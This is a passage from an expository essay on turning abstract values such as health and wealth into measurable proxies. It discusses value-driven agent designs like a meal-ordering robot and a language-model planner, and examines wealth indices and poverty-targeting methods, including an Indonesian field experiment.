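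Cranefield and colleagues may instead have used "indirect use" to mean that values influence decisions through norms and long-term goals. Earlier in their paper, they say that people base many decisions on such norms and goals, which they often choose because of their values. This reading fits the topics in the two abstracts much better than approximating wealth by money does.

The abstracts support only a narrower claim, that Miceli and Castelfranchi explained several features of values by a missing goal. Applying this explanation to proxies extends their theory. The attribution may still be correct, because an abstract leaves out most of a 25-page paper.

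### Could a proxy be complete?

A complete proxy would capture everything about a value that matters for comparing situations. If a value is a cut-off evaluation, a proxy could be complete for a goal that someone has restored to it, but not for the value as people ordinarily hold it, because the value does not specify everything the proxy would have to capture.

Schwartz treats values as broad goals that motivate people. On this view, a person who values security does have a goal, which is security. A proxy for it would be complete if it registered everything that contributed to security in every situation. This is possible in principle but unlikely for such a broad goal.

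Even a complete proxy for one value would not capture the conflicts between values that Schwartz's circle describes. In an example from Cranefield and colleagues, someone cycles to work through the rain, which is good for the environment, but arrives soaked at an important meeting. A complete measure of environmental care would include the benefit to the environment but not the problem of arriving soaked.

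Van der Weide and colleagues represent a value as an ordering of outcomes. Safety, for instance, orders outcomes by how safe they are. The ordering must be consistent, so that if a is at least as safe as b, and b is at least as safe as c, then a is at least as safe as c. But it does not have to rank every pair. On this account, a numerical proxy P is complete if it gives the same ranking as the value:

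P(a) > P(b) exactly when a ranks above b.

This is a modest requirement, since P does not need to show how much better a is. But no single number can meet it if the value leaves pairs like Ann and Bob unranked. Giving them different scores would rank them. Giving them the same score would fail once Ann's hearing improved slightly, from 4 to 5. She would be healthier than before, so her score would have to rise above Bob's, but the value still would not rank them because Bob would still hear much better and move less well. Two separate scores, for mobility and hearing, would match the value if those were the only aspects of health, and if one person ranked above another only when they did at least as well on both and better on one.

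Van der Weide and colleagues connect a value to measurable attributes through rules with exceptions. If one house is larger than another, and size contributes to comfort, there is reason to believe the larger house is more comfortable. Other people can object that an aspect of the value is wrong or missing. In the paper's example, one buyer measures cost by the purchase price, so staying in the current house counts as costing nothing. Someone could object that the buyer has forgotten maintenance, taxes and heating.

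A complete ranking may also not be enough to make a decision that involves several values. Suppose the buyer considers cost more important than a central location. If a house in the suburbs is $1 cheaper than one in the centre, the argument from cost wins, because the model uses only rankings and not the size of the difference. Van der Weide and colleagues call such results weird and suggest adding distances between attribute values. Designers who assign numbers to values, often by arranging the values in a diagram called a value tree, also need those distances.

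### When a means becomes an end

Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes a theory of where the most general values come from. Basic values, at the bottom, are experiences that people find rewarding or unpleasant largely without learning, such as food, pain and social esteem. Contextual values, above them, are actions or things that predict basic values in particular situations. Ultimate values, at the top, are general rules that people follow across situations. According to the theory, the brain chooses an ultimate value because following it seems the best way to obtain basic values, and the person then pursues it as an end.

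Rigoli illustrates this with Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. His choice determines what he would do in each of three places, and each action has a made-up probability of leading to reward. On the battlefield, for example, choosing conquest means charging the enemy, while choosing philosophy or luxury means running away.

| Ultimate value | Battlefield | Palace | Public square | Average |
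| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

The averages assume that he expects to spend equal time in each place. In the model, Alexander asks which ultimate value is most probable if he takes it as given that he will be rewarded. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an ultimate value u is then

P(u | reward) ∝ P(u) × Σ P(c) × P(reward | c, u),

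where P(u) is how attractive u was to begin with, P(c) is the probability of being in place c, and the sum covers the three places. If all three values were equally attractive to begin with, he would choose conquest. He would then pursue it in the palace too, where luxury would be more rewarding, although Rigoli notes that the model can be extended to let the current situation have some influence.

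The choice could also become outdated. If Alexander later spent 90% of his time in the palace and 5% in each of the other places, his chance of reward would be about 0.57 with luxury and 0.45 with conquest. He would keep pursuing conquest unless he reconsidered.

In this theory, an ultimate value is a kind of proxy for the basic values that made it attractive. A measure of territory could therefore be a nearly complete proxy for conquest and still be a poor guide to whether Alexander was getting the esteem that conquest was supposed to bring. The theory also suggests that the missing part of a cut-off evaluation could be the basic values that the person has stopped aiming at. Rigoli's example shows how this could work, but its numbers are not evidence that people's values develop this way.

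There is better evidence for the more general idea that a means can become rewarding. Rigoli cites experiments in which animals learn to associate a token with food. The token then reinforces actions that produce it, even if those actions never lead to food.

Castelfranchi has since made a similar point about money. He thinks it became the dominant aim of human activity because it is a means to everything, and so turned into an end in itself. Because money has many uses, it is often sensible for people to want it before they know what they will need it for, as when a 20-year-old saves without a particular goal.

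Problems arise when people want the money even where something else would serve their goals better. This resembles *surrogation*, in which people treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. When Household E puts most of its cash towards its mortgage, it has less money but the same wealth. Someone who uses money as a proxy for wealth can recognise the fall as an error in the proxy, but someone who has come to value money for itself will see a real loss. They may then keep the cash even when paying off the mortgage would save more in interest than the cash could earn.

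## How is an abstract value turned into numbers that an agent can use?

To follow the instruction "look after the user's health", a robot that orders dinner for an elderly user needs numbers it can use to rank a frozen meal against a pizza. To produce them, someone has to decide what health requires in this setting, pick quantities to represent those requirements, combine the quantities and choose a rule for acting on the result.

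### From values to requirements

The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel proposed a method for the first of these decisions in 2013. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) describes it as a *values hierarchy* with three levels. Values are the most general descriptions of what is desirable. Norms state what respecting a value requires in a particular context, and design requirements make the norms specific enough to guide a design. The step from a value to norms and requirements is called *specification*.

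One of his examples is housing for chickens. The figures in the first column below come from the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of one of his lectures. The other two columns are invented parallels.

| Level | Hens | Health | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Animal welfare | Health | Wealth |
| Norm | A hen should have enough living space | Adults should be physically active | A household should cope if it loses its income |
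| Requirement | At least 450 cm² of floor per hen, and 40 cm of height over at least 65% of the area | At least 8,000 steps a day | Savings of at least three months' spending |

An area of 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so someone who saw only the requirement might not guess that the value behind it was animal welfare. At the lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cared about welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that this question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it.

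Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) point out in *Designing for Human Rights in AI* that the steps down the hierarchy are not deductions. Nobody could derive 450 cm² from the meaning of "animal welfare", and people who share the value can disagree about the figure. Norms that suit one context may be insufficient or irrelevant in another.

Going up the hierarchy, designers ask what each item is *for the sake of*. The floor area is for the sake of living space, which is for the sake of welfare. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four relations that the phrase can cover, which for health might look like this:

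- Taking a prescribed drug is a means to health.
- Being able to climb stairs again is a goal, and achieving it contributes to health.
- Learning to cook enables someone to eat well, but does not make them healthier by itself.
- Giving up night shifts removes an obstacle to health.

Knowing how a proxy relates to the value helps in choosing what to measure. Attendance at a programme's cooking classes only enables better health, so it could double without anyone becoming healthier. Someone is much less likely to regain the ability to climb stairs without becoming healthier.

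Before specifying a value, someone has to decide what it means in general, a step van de Poel calls *conceptualisation*. Veissier et al. explain in *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* that the meaning of animal welfare is contested. One theory holds that it consists of pleasant mental states, while another ties it to the kind of life an animal leads. A designer might measure stress in hens under the first theory, or check whether they can nest under the second. The RSPCA (2025), a British animal charity, includes both ideas in its standards for laying hens, which list freedom from fear and distress and freedom to express normal behaviour, then set numbered requirements that farms must meet.

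The Delft Design for Values Institute objects that van de Poel's diagram leaves conceptualisation out, and proposes a fourth level for it. This seems right, because two people who argue about the size of a cage may be disagreeing about what welfare is. Van de Poel suggests using the hierarchy to locate such disagreements.

### When is a specification adequate?

In his lecture slides *Design for values*, van de Poel tests requirements by asking whether meeting them counts as respecting the value. His biofuel example shows why one requirement may not be enough. One of his norms under sustainability is to avoid raising food prices. A non-edible crop can still raise food prices if farmers plant it on land that used to grow food, so van de Poel requires both that the crop is non-edible and that it does not compete for farmland.

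The test depends on judgement, and designers can be tempted to apply it leniently. Van de Poel suggests specifying one of two conflicting values differently, for example by understanding privacy as consent instead of secrecy, but warns that this may relax the value unacceptably. A clinic that finds it hard to improve its patients' mobility could similarly decide that health is mainly a matter of blood pressure.

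A specification also tends to replace a matter of degree with a threshold. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) treats norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. A cage with 440 cm² per hen fails the condition, while cages with 450 cm² and 2,000 cm² per hen both pass. The paper adds that norms may fail to promote the values they were meant for, so somebody has to keep checking them. In an example from van de Poel's lecture, energy-efficient light bulbs each used less energy, but people put lamps in more places, and the expected sustainability benefits did not appear.

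### Choosing what to measure

Floor area is easy to measure, but many norms have no obvious quantity to measure. Decision analysts use the term *attribute* for a quantity that measures an objective. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes three types. A *natural* attribute is already in general use and has an accepted meaning. A *constructed* attribute is a scale that people design for the purpose, often with a description of each level. A *proxy* attribute measures the objective indirectly.

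| Type | Health | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | Years of survival after an operation | Net worth in dollars |
| Constructed | A mobility scale from 0 to 10, with a description of each level | A security scale from 1 (could not pay a small bill) to 5 (could live for a year without income) |
| Proxy | Blood pressure | Money held |

An attribute's type depends on the objective. Years of survival is a natural attribute if the objective is to live longer, but a proxy if the objective is health in general.

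*Science, values and animal welfare* gives the example of a building inspector who has to report on the height of a rooming house and on its overall safety. The inspector can measure the height directly after deciding which parts of the building to include. Safety has no natural attribute to measure, so the inspector would have to construct one by deciding, for instance, how a weak balcony compares with a blocked fire exit.

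Keeney and Gregory want attributes to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Here is how two common measures might do on these tests:

| Test | Blood pressure, for health | Net worth, for wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unambiguous: a reading has one clear meaning | Yes, under standard conditions | Yes, once people agree what to include |
| Comprehensive: it covers the consequences that matter | No, it misses arthritis and depression | Mostly, but it misses a state pension |
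| Direct: it describes what people care about | No, people care about what it leads to | Fairly |
| Operational: people can obtain it and use it to weigh options | Easy to obtain, hard to weigh | Harder to obtain, because someone must value the house |
| Understandable: others can follow what it means | Partly | Yes |

Proxies are hard to weigh against other things. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) starts from an argument by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa that assessing preferences over proxies is complex. For example, to say how much it is worth to lower a patient's blood pressure by ten points, someone has to judge how much this would reduce the risk of a stroke and how bad a stroke would be, usually without separating the two judgments.

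*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a way to separate them. The decision maker first predicts the objectives from the attributes and then weighs the objectives. If the ten points prevent two strokes per 100 patients, and preventing a stroke is worth $50,000, the reduction is worth $1,000 per patient. If a better trial later shows that it prevents only one stroke per 100 patients, the figure falls to $500, and nobody has to reconsider the $50,000 value.

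### Symptoms and parts

Most values need several indicators. The right way to combine them depends on whether they are effects of one underlying state, like symptoms (a reflective model), or parts that make up the value (a formative model).

Suppose a doctor estimates how severe an infection is by averaging four symptom scores. Each score equals the true severity plus an independent error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 2. The typical error in the average is then 2/√4, or 1. If the doctor drops one symptom, the typical error rises to 2/√3, or about 1.15. The average is slightly noisier but still estimates the same severity.

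Leaving out a part of wealth can change which household ranks as wealthier. Suppose that Household A's wealth of 150 (in thousands of dollars) consists of 2 in money and 148 in its house, while Household B's wealth of 10 consists of 5 in money and a car worth 5. Without housing, A's total falls to 2 and B's stays at 10, so B ranks as the wealthier of the two. More accurate bank records would not correct this, because the total now measures only wealth outside the home.

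Statistical methods that drop any indicator poorly correlated with the others require care. A poor correlation suggests that an indicator is mostly noise if all the indicators are symptoms of one illness. But if they measure different parts of health, such as hearing and walking, it may only mean that people who hear badly often walk well. Dropping hearing would then make deaf people look healthier than they are.

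The same indicator can play both roles. Pain is a symptom of arthritis and also part of what makes arthritis bad for health. A doctor with a good scan could diagnose arthritis without asking about pain, but could not leave pain out of a measure of the patient's health. A painkiller relieves pain without reducing the damage to the joint, so a lower pain score would reflect a real improvement in health but would be a misleading sign that the arthritis had improved.

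### An agent that chooses dinner

Cranefield and colleagues use van de Poel's hierarchy to design a simplified robot that orders and serves meals. The root of their *value tree* is the robot's main value, supporting the user. The level below has three groups of values from Schwartz's circle: self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Following the user's decision, health, wealth and sustainability are the four concrete values on the next level. Each leads to a goal, so the robot may aim for a desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable meal.

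The designers also annotate the robot's plans with their effects on the concrete values, such as health and "desire" (giving the user the meal they want). For example, eating pizza has a health effect of −5, and walking to the local pizzeria has a health effect of +4. The robot can walk only in good weather, which has a probability of 50%, and otherwise drives. The expected health effect of a local pizza is therefore −5 + 0.5 × 4 = −3.

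For each value v, the agent stores a target, T(v), and a Value State, S(v), which represents how satisfied the value currently is. S(v) decays over time, so a value becomes more pressing if nothing has promoted it lately. Cranefield and colleagues leave the rate of decay open. The current importance of v when the agent is pursuing goal g is

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v)).

The first term, sal(v, g), is the *salience* of the value, or how much it matters for that goal. The function f converts the gap between target and state into importance. Cranefield and colleagues use f(x) = max(x, 0)², so doubling a gap quadruples its importance, and a value at or above its target has no importance. The agent adds up the importance that would remain after each plan and picks the plan with the lowest total.

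In the paper's first scenario, all targets are 100 and all saliences are equal, so we can set them to 1. The states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Before dinner, the total is 0 + 50² + 20² + 80² = 9,300. The robot can serve a frozen meal, toast, or a pizza from either a local company or a cheaper multinational that the paper calls "evil".

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total afterwards |
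| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

The frozen meal would leave health at 60, wealth at 73 and sustainability at 35, so its total is 40² + 27² + 65² = 6,554. Desire adds nothing because it is already above its target.

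The frozen meal therefore wins, but Cranefield and colleagues report that the local pizza is the best choice in this scenario. In their published numbers, the frozen meal is better than the local pizza for health, wealth and sustainability, so no positive saliences could make the pizza win while desire is above its target. One of the printed numbers may be wrong, or the program may differ from the formula. Two of their other results do fit the annotations. The frozen meal wins when all four values are equally important, and toast wins when wealth overrides everything else.

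By this formula, the user would also be better off skipping dinner than eating either pizza, since both leave the total above 9,300. The value tree does not include being fed, so the robot serves dinner only because getting the user to eat is a separate goal.

### How much depends on the health numbers?

Toast has a health effect of −10 because Cranefield and colleagues consider it nutritionally inadequate. Another designer might think one dinner of toast does no harm, and enter 0. Health would then stay at 50, and the total for toast would be 50² + 21² + 60² = 6,541. This is 13 less than the total for the frozen meal, so the robot would serve toast.

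The choice is less sensitive to the frozen meal's annotation. Its health effect could fall from +10 to −1 and the meal would still beat toast, whose health effect is −10. Leaving health out would make toast win, by 4,041 to 4,954, because health is part of this total rather than a symptom of it.

The choice of scale also affects the decision. Suppose the designers measured health from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100, and halved its target, state and effects to match. The meals and the user would be the same, but the health gaps would be half as large and their squares a quarter as large. The frozen meal would score 5,354 and toast 4,941, so the robot would serve toast. If the designers noticed the problem, they could prevent it by making the salience of health four times as large. Van de Poel argues more generally that the result of a weighted calculation depends on the measurement scale, and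 that calculating is not necessarily more objective than other ways of resolving conflicts between values.

### The agent never observes the user's health

The robot's number for health rises from 50 to 60 after a frozen meal because a designer assigned "+10" to the plan for eating one. The number would rise by the same amount if the user left half the meal, and it would decay if the user spent a week eating well with relatives. Unlike a blood pressure reading, which is also an imperfect measure of health, the number does not depend on the user's body.

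Osman and d'Inverno's measure of fairness is more like a blood pressure reading in this respect, because its result depends on how much help people ask for and offer.

Errors in annotations can also accumulate, unlike the constant error of a blood pressure cuff that always reads ten points too high. Suppose there were a true level of health on the robot's scale, and each frozen meal added 4 to it instead of the annotated 10. If we ignore decay and income, the robot serves the frozen meal on the first four evenings, after which it records health as 90 when the true level is 66. On the fifth evening it switches to toast, because health seems nearly satisfied and wealth has fallen to 52. With the correct annotation, it would have served the frozen meal again.

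The formula would work equally well if S(health) came from a sensor or a doctor's assessment, so this is not a flaw in the formula. Cranefield and colleagues wanted a consistent way to choose between plans and do not present the Value State as a medical measurement. But a user who saw "health: 90" on the robot's screen could easily mistake it for one.

### Values as water tanks

Heidari, Jensen and Dignum, in *Simulations with Values*, use a related design for simulated people in a fishing village. Each of Schwartz's ten values has a tank that holds between 0 and 100 units. Every tank loses 5 units per time step, and actions that serve the value refill it. If λ is the level of the tank and τ is the importance of the value, its priority is

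priority = 100 × (τ − λ)/τ.

Suppose a villager gives universalism (concern for all people and for nature) an importance of 60, and its tank is at 30. Universalism then has a priority of 50. If power has an importance of 25 and its tank is at 20, its priority is 20, so the villager attends to universalism first. The selection rule printed in the paper picks the lowest priority, but the text makes clear that the highest should win.

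An action adds (100 − τ) × σ to the tank, where σ is larger for bigger actions such as buying a house. If σ is 0.5, an action adds 20 to universalism and 37.5 to power. People therefore have to do more for the values that matter most to them. A value with an importance of 100 gains nothing from any action, so its tank only drains.

The dinner robot adds up the effects of each meal on all its values. A villager instead picks the most urgent value, or several if their priorities are nearly equal, and considers only actions that serve the chosen values. A value tree links values to actions, and parts of the tree can differ between people. One villager may care for the environment by buying an electric car, while another, who worries about the batteries, takes the bus.

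An action can also serve more than one value, but it raises only the tank of the value that motivated it. If someone becomes a captain for the sake of universalism rather than power, the universalism tank rises and the power tank does not. This may be a reasonable way to represent what a person finds satisfying, but it would not work for wealth, because someone who becomes a captain to be close to nature still receives a captain's pay.

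The simulated villagers' satisfaction is just the levels in their tanks, so the levels cannot mismeasure it, although the tanks may be a poor model of real villagers. A household robot that used the same tanks to track its user's satisfaction could misjudge it.

### Value scores from a language model

Fixed annotations assign toast the same health effect whether the user has eaten it once this month or every day. Designers could write more detailed rules, but they would soon need a great many. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to judge these effects instead.

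Their system, ValuePlanner, controls an agent in a simulated home. It uses seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten, including hedonism, achievement and two kinds of security. Wealth is not one of them, and the closest to health is physiological security, which covers things like hunger and energy. A set of weights gives each agent its personality. If **w** contains the weights and Δ**V**ₜ contains the gains in the seven values at step t, the total gain is

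ΔV = Σ **w** · Δ**V**ₜ.

One language model proposes a series of subgoals that should make this total large, and another criticises the proposal. A conventional planning program then works out the actions and rejects subgoals that the agent cannot reach. A separate model later scores each step in the record of what happened from −10 to 10 on every value. It is instructed to account for context and repetition, so reading a book should score higher if the agent has turned on the light, and wiping a table that is already clean should add very little.

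Zhang and colleagues tested five personalities, each from two starting states. ValuePlanner's average total was 17.1, compared with 7.6 to 11.9 for four other designs. However, the agent's priorities were no easier to infer from its actions. When a language model tried to infer them, its agreement with the true order was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and between 0.75 and 0.81 for the other designs. The higher total is therefore better evidence that ValuePlanner finds plans the scoring model rates highly than that it follows a particular personality more faithfully.

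The scores also need checking against something other than a language model. Zhang and colleagues showed 13 people pairs of records from the same scenario and asked which better fulfilled each value. Their answers correlated strongly with the model's scores. This supports using the model in place of human judges, who could not score thousands of steps.

But the people and the model were both judging records of behaviour, so their agreement does not show that either was right about the effects. The simulation tracks the agent's energy and hunger, which gives the scoring model some information about the agent's condition. In a real home, a log might list a week of frozen meals without recording that the user left half of each one. A person and a language model could both read that log and wrongly conclude that the user was eating well.

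## How well do the usual measures of wealth work?

The dinner robot lowers its figure for the user's wealth when it orders a pizza, but it has no data on the user's house or pension. Economists measure wealth better because they ask households what they earn, spend and own. They still have to choose between several measures, each of which leaves something out.

### What counts as wealth

The economist Stephen Jenkins defined wealth in 1990 as the monetary value, at a point in time, of someone's "current and future claims over resources". Burchardt, Vaughan and Robeyns (2026), in *The bottom line and the top line*, use this definition to work out what a measure of extreme wealth might include. Money, shares, houses, land and businesses qualify, and so do pension rights, which are claims on future income. A nurse could arguably also count her training, which lets her earn a salary for decades,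 and a brother who would pay her rent in an emergency. Surveys do not usually count skills or relatives as wealth. One common rule includes only what the owner could sell, which also excludes most state pensions.

Counting pensions as wealth can make a large difference to measured inequality. In the table of five households, D has 390 (in thousands of dollars) and B has 10, so D is 39 times as wealthy. Suppose every household also has the right to a state pension worth 200. Counting these pensions raises D's wealth to 590 and B's to 210, so D is less than three times as wealthy, and D's share of the total falls from 39% to about 30%. Nobody has gained or lost anything, and D still has 380 more than B. The example assumes equal pensions, but the ratio would also fall whenever pension rights are more equal than other wealth.

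Researchers who cannot add up everything a household owns often use its income, its consumption or a list of its possessions instead.

| Measure | What it leaves out | Who can look poorer than they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Savings, houses and other things already owned | A retired couple in a large house with no mortgage |
| Consumption | Anything the household could spend but doesn't | A rich miser |
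| Net worth | Earning power, help from relatives and usually state pensions | A new doctor with student loans |
| Count of possessions | Debts, bank balances and what each item is worth | A family with large savings and few belongings |

Many economists who study poor countries prefer consumption to income as a measure of wealth. People save in good months and borrow in bad ones, so their spending tends to follow their long-run resources more closely than their earnings do. Spending is also easier to measure than income in most villages. But spending still fluctuates. For example, a family that pays for a wedding looks richer that year.

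All four measures usually treat the household as one unit. Burchardt and colleagues point out that its members may share everything, some things or nothing, so a woman with no access to her husband's account can count as wealthy.

### Building an index from possessions

Some large surveys, such as the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover dozens of countries, record things like whether a family has a radio instead of asking about income or spending. Filmer and Pritchett (2001), in *Estimating Wealth Effects Without Expenditure Data—or Tears*, proposed a way to turn such answers into a single number.

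One study used an Indian survey of about 88,000 households from 1992 and 1993, which had 21 items suitable for measuring wealth. Eight were possessions, such as a clock, a bicycle or a car. Twelve described the home, including its toilet, water supply, lighting, cooking fuel and building materials. The last was whether the household owned more than six acres of land.

The difficulty is deciding how much each item should count. Prices would be a natural choice, but the survey did not record them. Equal weights would make a clock count as much as a car. Filmer and Pritchett instead used principal component analysis, the technique that Borsboom compared to taking a sum. It starts by putting every item on a common scale, and then finds the weighted total that varies most between households. The result is the *first principal component*:

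index = Σ fᵢ × (aᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if the household has item i and 0 if it doesn't, mᵢ is the average of aᵢ across households, sᵢ is its standard deviation, and fᵢ is the weight the technique finds.

An item gets a large weight if households that have it also tend to have the other items. Suppose the only items are televisions, refrigerators and land. Televisions and refrigerators have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and land has a correlation of 0.1 with each of them. The weights are then 0.69 for televisions, 0.69 for refrigerators and 0.22 for land. However valuable land is, it gets a low weight because it is only weakly correlated with the other two items.

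Having an item raises the index by fᵢ/sᵢ. These are some of the amounts for India:

| Item | Change in the index |
| --- | --- |
| Car | +1.21 |
| Refrigerator | +1.04 |
| Television | +0.83 |
| Flush toilet | +0.75 |
| Electric lighting | +0.57 |
| Clock or watch | +0.54 |
| Radio | +0.51 |
| Bicycle | +0.26 |
| More than six acres of land | +0.10 |
| Cooking with wood, dung or coal | −0.67 |

Two hypothetical families differ only in these items. A farming family has a clock, a bicycle and seven acres, and cooks with wood. Its items add up to 0.54 + 0.26 + 0.10 − 0.67 = 0.23. A family in town has a clock, electric lighting, a television and a flush toilet, and cooks with gas. Its items add up to 2.69. The difference of 2.46 is larger than the average gap of 2.07 between the poorest 40% of the population and the middle 40%. Yet the farm may be worth more than everything the town family owns.

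The car's weight is also odd. Cars and bicycles have almost the same fᵢ, 0.129 and 0.130. A car adds nearly five times as much to the index as a bicycle only because cars were rare, which makes sᵢ small. The result is sensible here, since cars cost more than bicycles, but the same arithmetic would give a large weight to any rare possession with the same fᵢ.

The main weakness, which Filmer and Pritchett acknowledge, is that nothing in the method guarantees that the index measures wealth. They assume that the items are correlated because of long-run wealth, and say they cannot test this directly. The first component accounts for only 26% of the variation in the 21 items, and it may partly reflect whether a family lives near a power line. Kerala and Assam had almost the same economic output per person, but the index put 15% of Kerala's people and 58% of Assam's among the poorest 40% of Indians.

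### Does the index agree with consumption?

India's survey had no spending data, so Filmer and Pritchett checked the method in three countries where surveys recorded both possessions and consumption. They adjusted consumption for household size and compared how the two measures ranked households.

| Country | Rank correlation | Share of the poorest 40% by consumption who are also in the poorest 40% by possessions |
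| --- | --- | --- |
| Nepal | 0.64 | 65% |
| Indonesia | 0.56 | 64% |
| Pakistan | 0.43 | 61% |

The agreement is real but moderate, since two unrelated rankings would overlap by 40%. Only 4% to 5% of the poorest group by consumption were in the richest fifth by possessions. Large disagreements are more common in the other direction. In Pakistan, a fifth of the households that spent the most were among the poorest 40% by possessions.

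When the two measures disagree, either could be wrong. Filmer and Pritchett regard both the index of possessions and consumption as proxies for long-run wealth, so they tested which better predicted whether children went to school. In Pakistan, children in the richest fifth by possessions were 37 percentage points more likely to be enrolled than those in the poorest fifth, after adjusting for things like the child's age. When the fifths were based on consumption, the gap was 28 points. Further tests suggested that consumption was the noisier proxy in Pakistan and Indonesia, and that the index was noisier in Nepal.

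This is decent evidence that possessions can be as informative as spending for studying education, but weaker evidence that they measure wealth better, because some of the items might affect schooling directly. Electric light makes it easier to study in the evening, and piped water saves children from fetching it. An index that includes both could predict enrolment well for reasons that have little to do with wealth.

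### Tests that decide who gets aid

Governments also use possessions to decide which families are poor enough for aid. In rich countries, officials can check an applicant's income. Where most people work informally and have no payslips, many governments use a *proxy means test*, which predicts consumption from traits that a visitor can see. Researchers use regression on an existing survey to find how consumption varies with traits such as roof type, education and family size. Officials then record the same traits for every household and give aid to those with the lowest predicted consumption.

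Such a test can make an *exclusion error*, when a poor household gets nothing, or an *inclusion error*, when a household that is not poor gets aid. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed several versions of the test with data from nine African countries. The standard version helped filter out people who were not poor, but it excluded many poor people, which reduced its effect on poverty.

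For example, suppose ten families have brick houses and motorcycles. Eight of them consume $5 a day per person, and two consume $1.50 because the main earner is ill. The average is $4.30, so an ordinary regression predicts $4.30 for all ten, and the two poor families do not qualify. *Quantile regression* can predict a low percentile instead of the average. If it predicted $1.50 for all ten, the two poor families would qualify, but so would the eight that are not poor, because no formula that uses only houses and motorcycles can tell the ten families apart. Brown and colleagues found that methods like this, which focus on the poor, generally did better than the standard one.

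### An experiment in Indonesia

Neighbours would probably know which two families had someone ill. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) tested in Indonesia whether neighbours would identify poor households better than a formula. The country's main cash programme was meant for the poorest third of households, but the World Bank estimated that in 2005 and 2006 it missed 47% of the poor and gave 45% of its money to people who were not poor. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in the programme because of protests about who was on the list.

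The experiment covered 640 neighbourhoods in three provinces, with an average of 54 households each. A survey company first measured the consumption of a random sample of households. The researchers then randomly assigned each neighbourhood one of three methods for choosing who would receive a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage. They fixed the number of recipients in advance, at about 30% of households overall.

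In 209 neighbourhoods, government surveyors visited every home and recorded 49 indicators. The formulas for estimating consumption from these indicators differed by district and explained 48% of the variation in consumption on average.

In another 214, residents ranked each other at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best-off. He held up cards with the names of two households, asked which was better off, and pinned the cards to the string. He then added the other households one at a time. The poorest households on the string got the money.

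The remaining 217 used a hybrid method. Residents held the same kind of meeting, and surveyors then visited the households ranked poorest. They visited one and a half times as many households as could be paid, and the formula determined which of these were paid.

Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if it consumed less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices. The table adds their estimated differences to the error rates under the test.

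| | Test | Community | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All households wrongly included or excluded | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Households that were not poor but got money | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Poor households that got nothing | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Very poor households that got nothing | 48% | 47% | 47% |

All three methods missed about half of the poor. Drawing lots would have missed about 70% of them and paid 30% of those who were not poor, so the methods were only moderately better than chance. The test did slightly better than the other two, but most of its advantage came from households near the poverty line, and the small differences for the very poor could easily be due to chance. When Alatas and colleagues simulated a larger programme that paid about $10 a month, the poverty rate fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the test and to 32.0% with either alternative. The differences between the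 methods were not statistically significant.

People were much happier with the community's choices than with the test's. Comment boxes contained about 60% fewer complaints, and residents wanted to add or remove fewer names. Neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate in 57% of places that used the test, about 94% of those that used a meeting and about 76% of those that used the hybrid. Meetings cost $65 per village, compared with $146 for the test and $166 for the hybrid. The hybrid was also no more accurate than a meeting.

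### Were the villagers wrong?

Local leaders might have steered the money to their relatives. To check this, the researchers invited only leaders picked by the neighbourhood head to half of the meetings. These meetings had about the same error rate as the open ones. Community meetings were also about 7 percentage points less likely than the test to choose leaders and their relatives.

Fatigue may explain some of the villagers' errors, and errors of this kind are mistakes under any definition of poverty. Meetings took 1.7 hours on average, and the facilitator presented the households in random order. In community meetings, the first household was about 6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, though this estimate is imprecise. At the start of a meeting, the villagers did slightly better than the test, even when judged by consumption.

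One explanation is that villagers had a different idea of poverty. In a survey before the experiment, people had privately ranked some of their neighbours and placed themselves on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues compared each method's lists with these rankings and with consumption.

| Rank correlation of the list with | Test | Community | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
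| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The test is better if poverty means low consumption, but the meeting is better if poverty is judged by neighbours' private rankings or by people's ratings of themselves. The agreement with private rankings is unsurprising, because the meeting also relied on neighbours' rankings. The self-ratings are more informative, because they suggest that the meetings came closer to people's own sense of how poor they were.

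Villagers took more than consumption into account. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows about 10 percentile points poorer and households whose head had little schooling about 3 points poorer. They ranked families with links to local leaders about 9 points richer, and also ranked families as richer if more of the family's savings were in a bank. They did not rank families as richer for spending money on tobacco and alcohol, and if anything ranked them as poorer.

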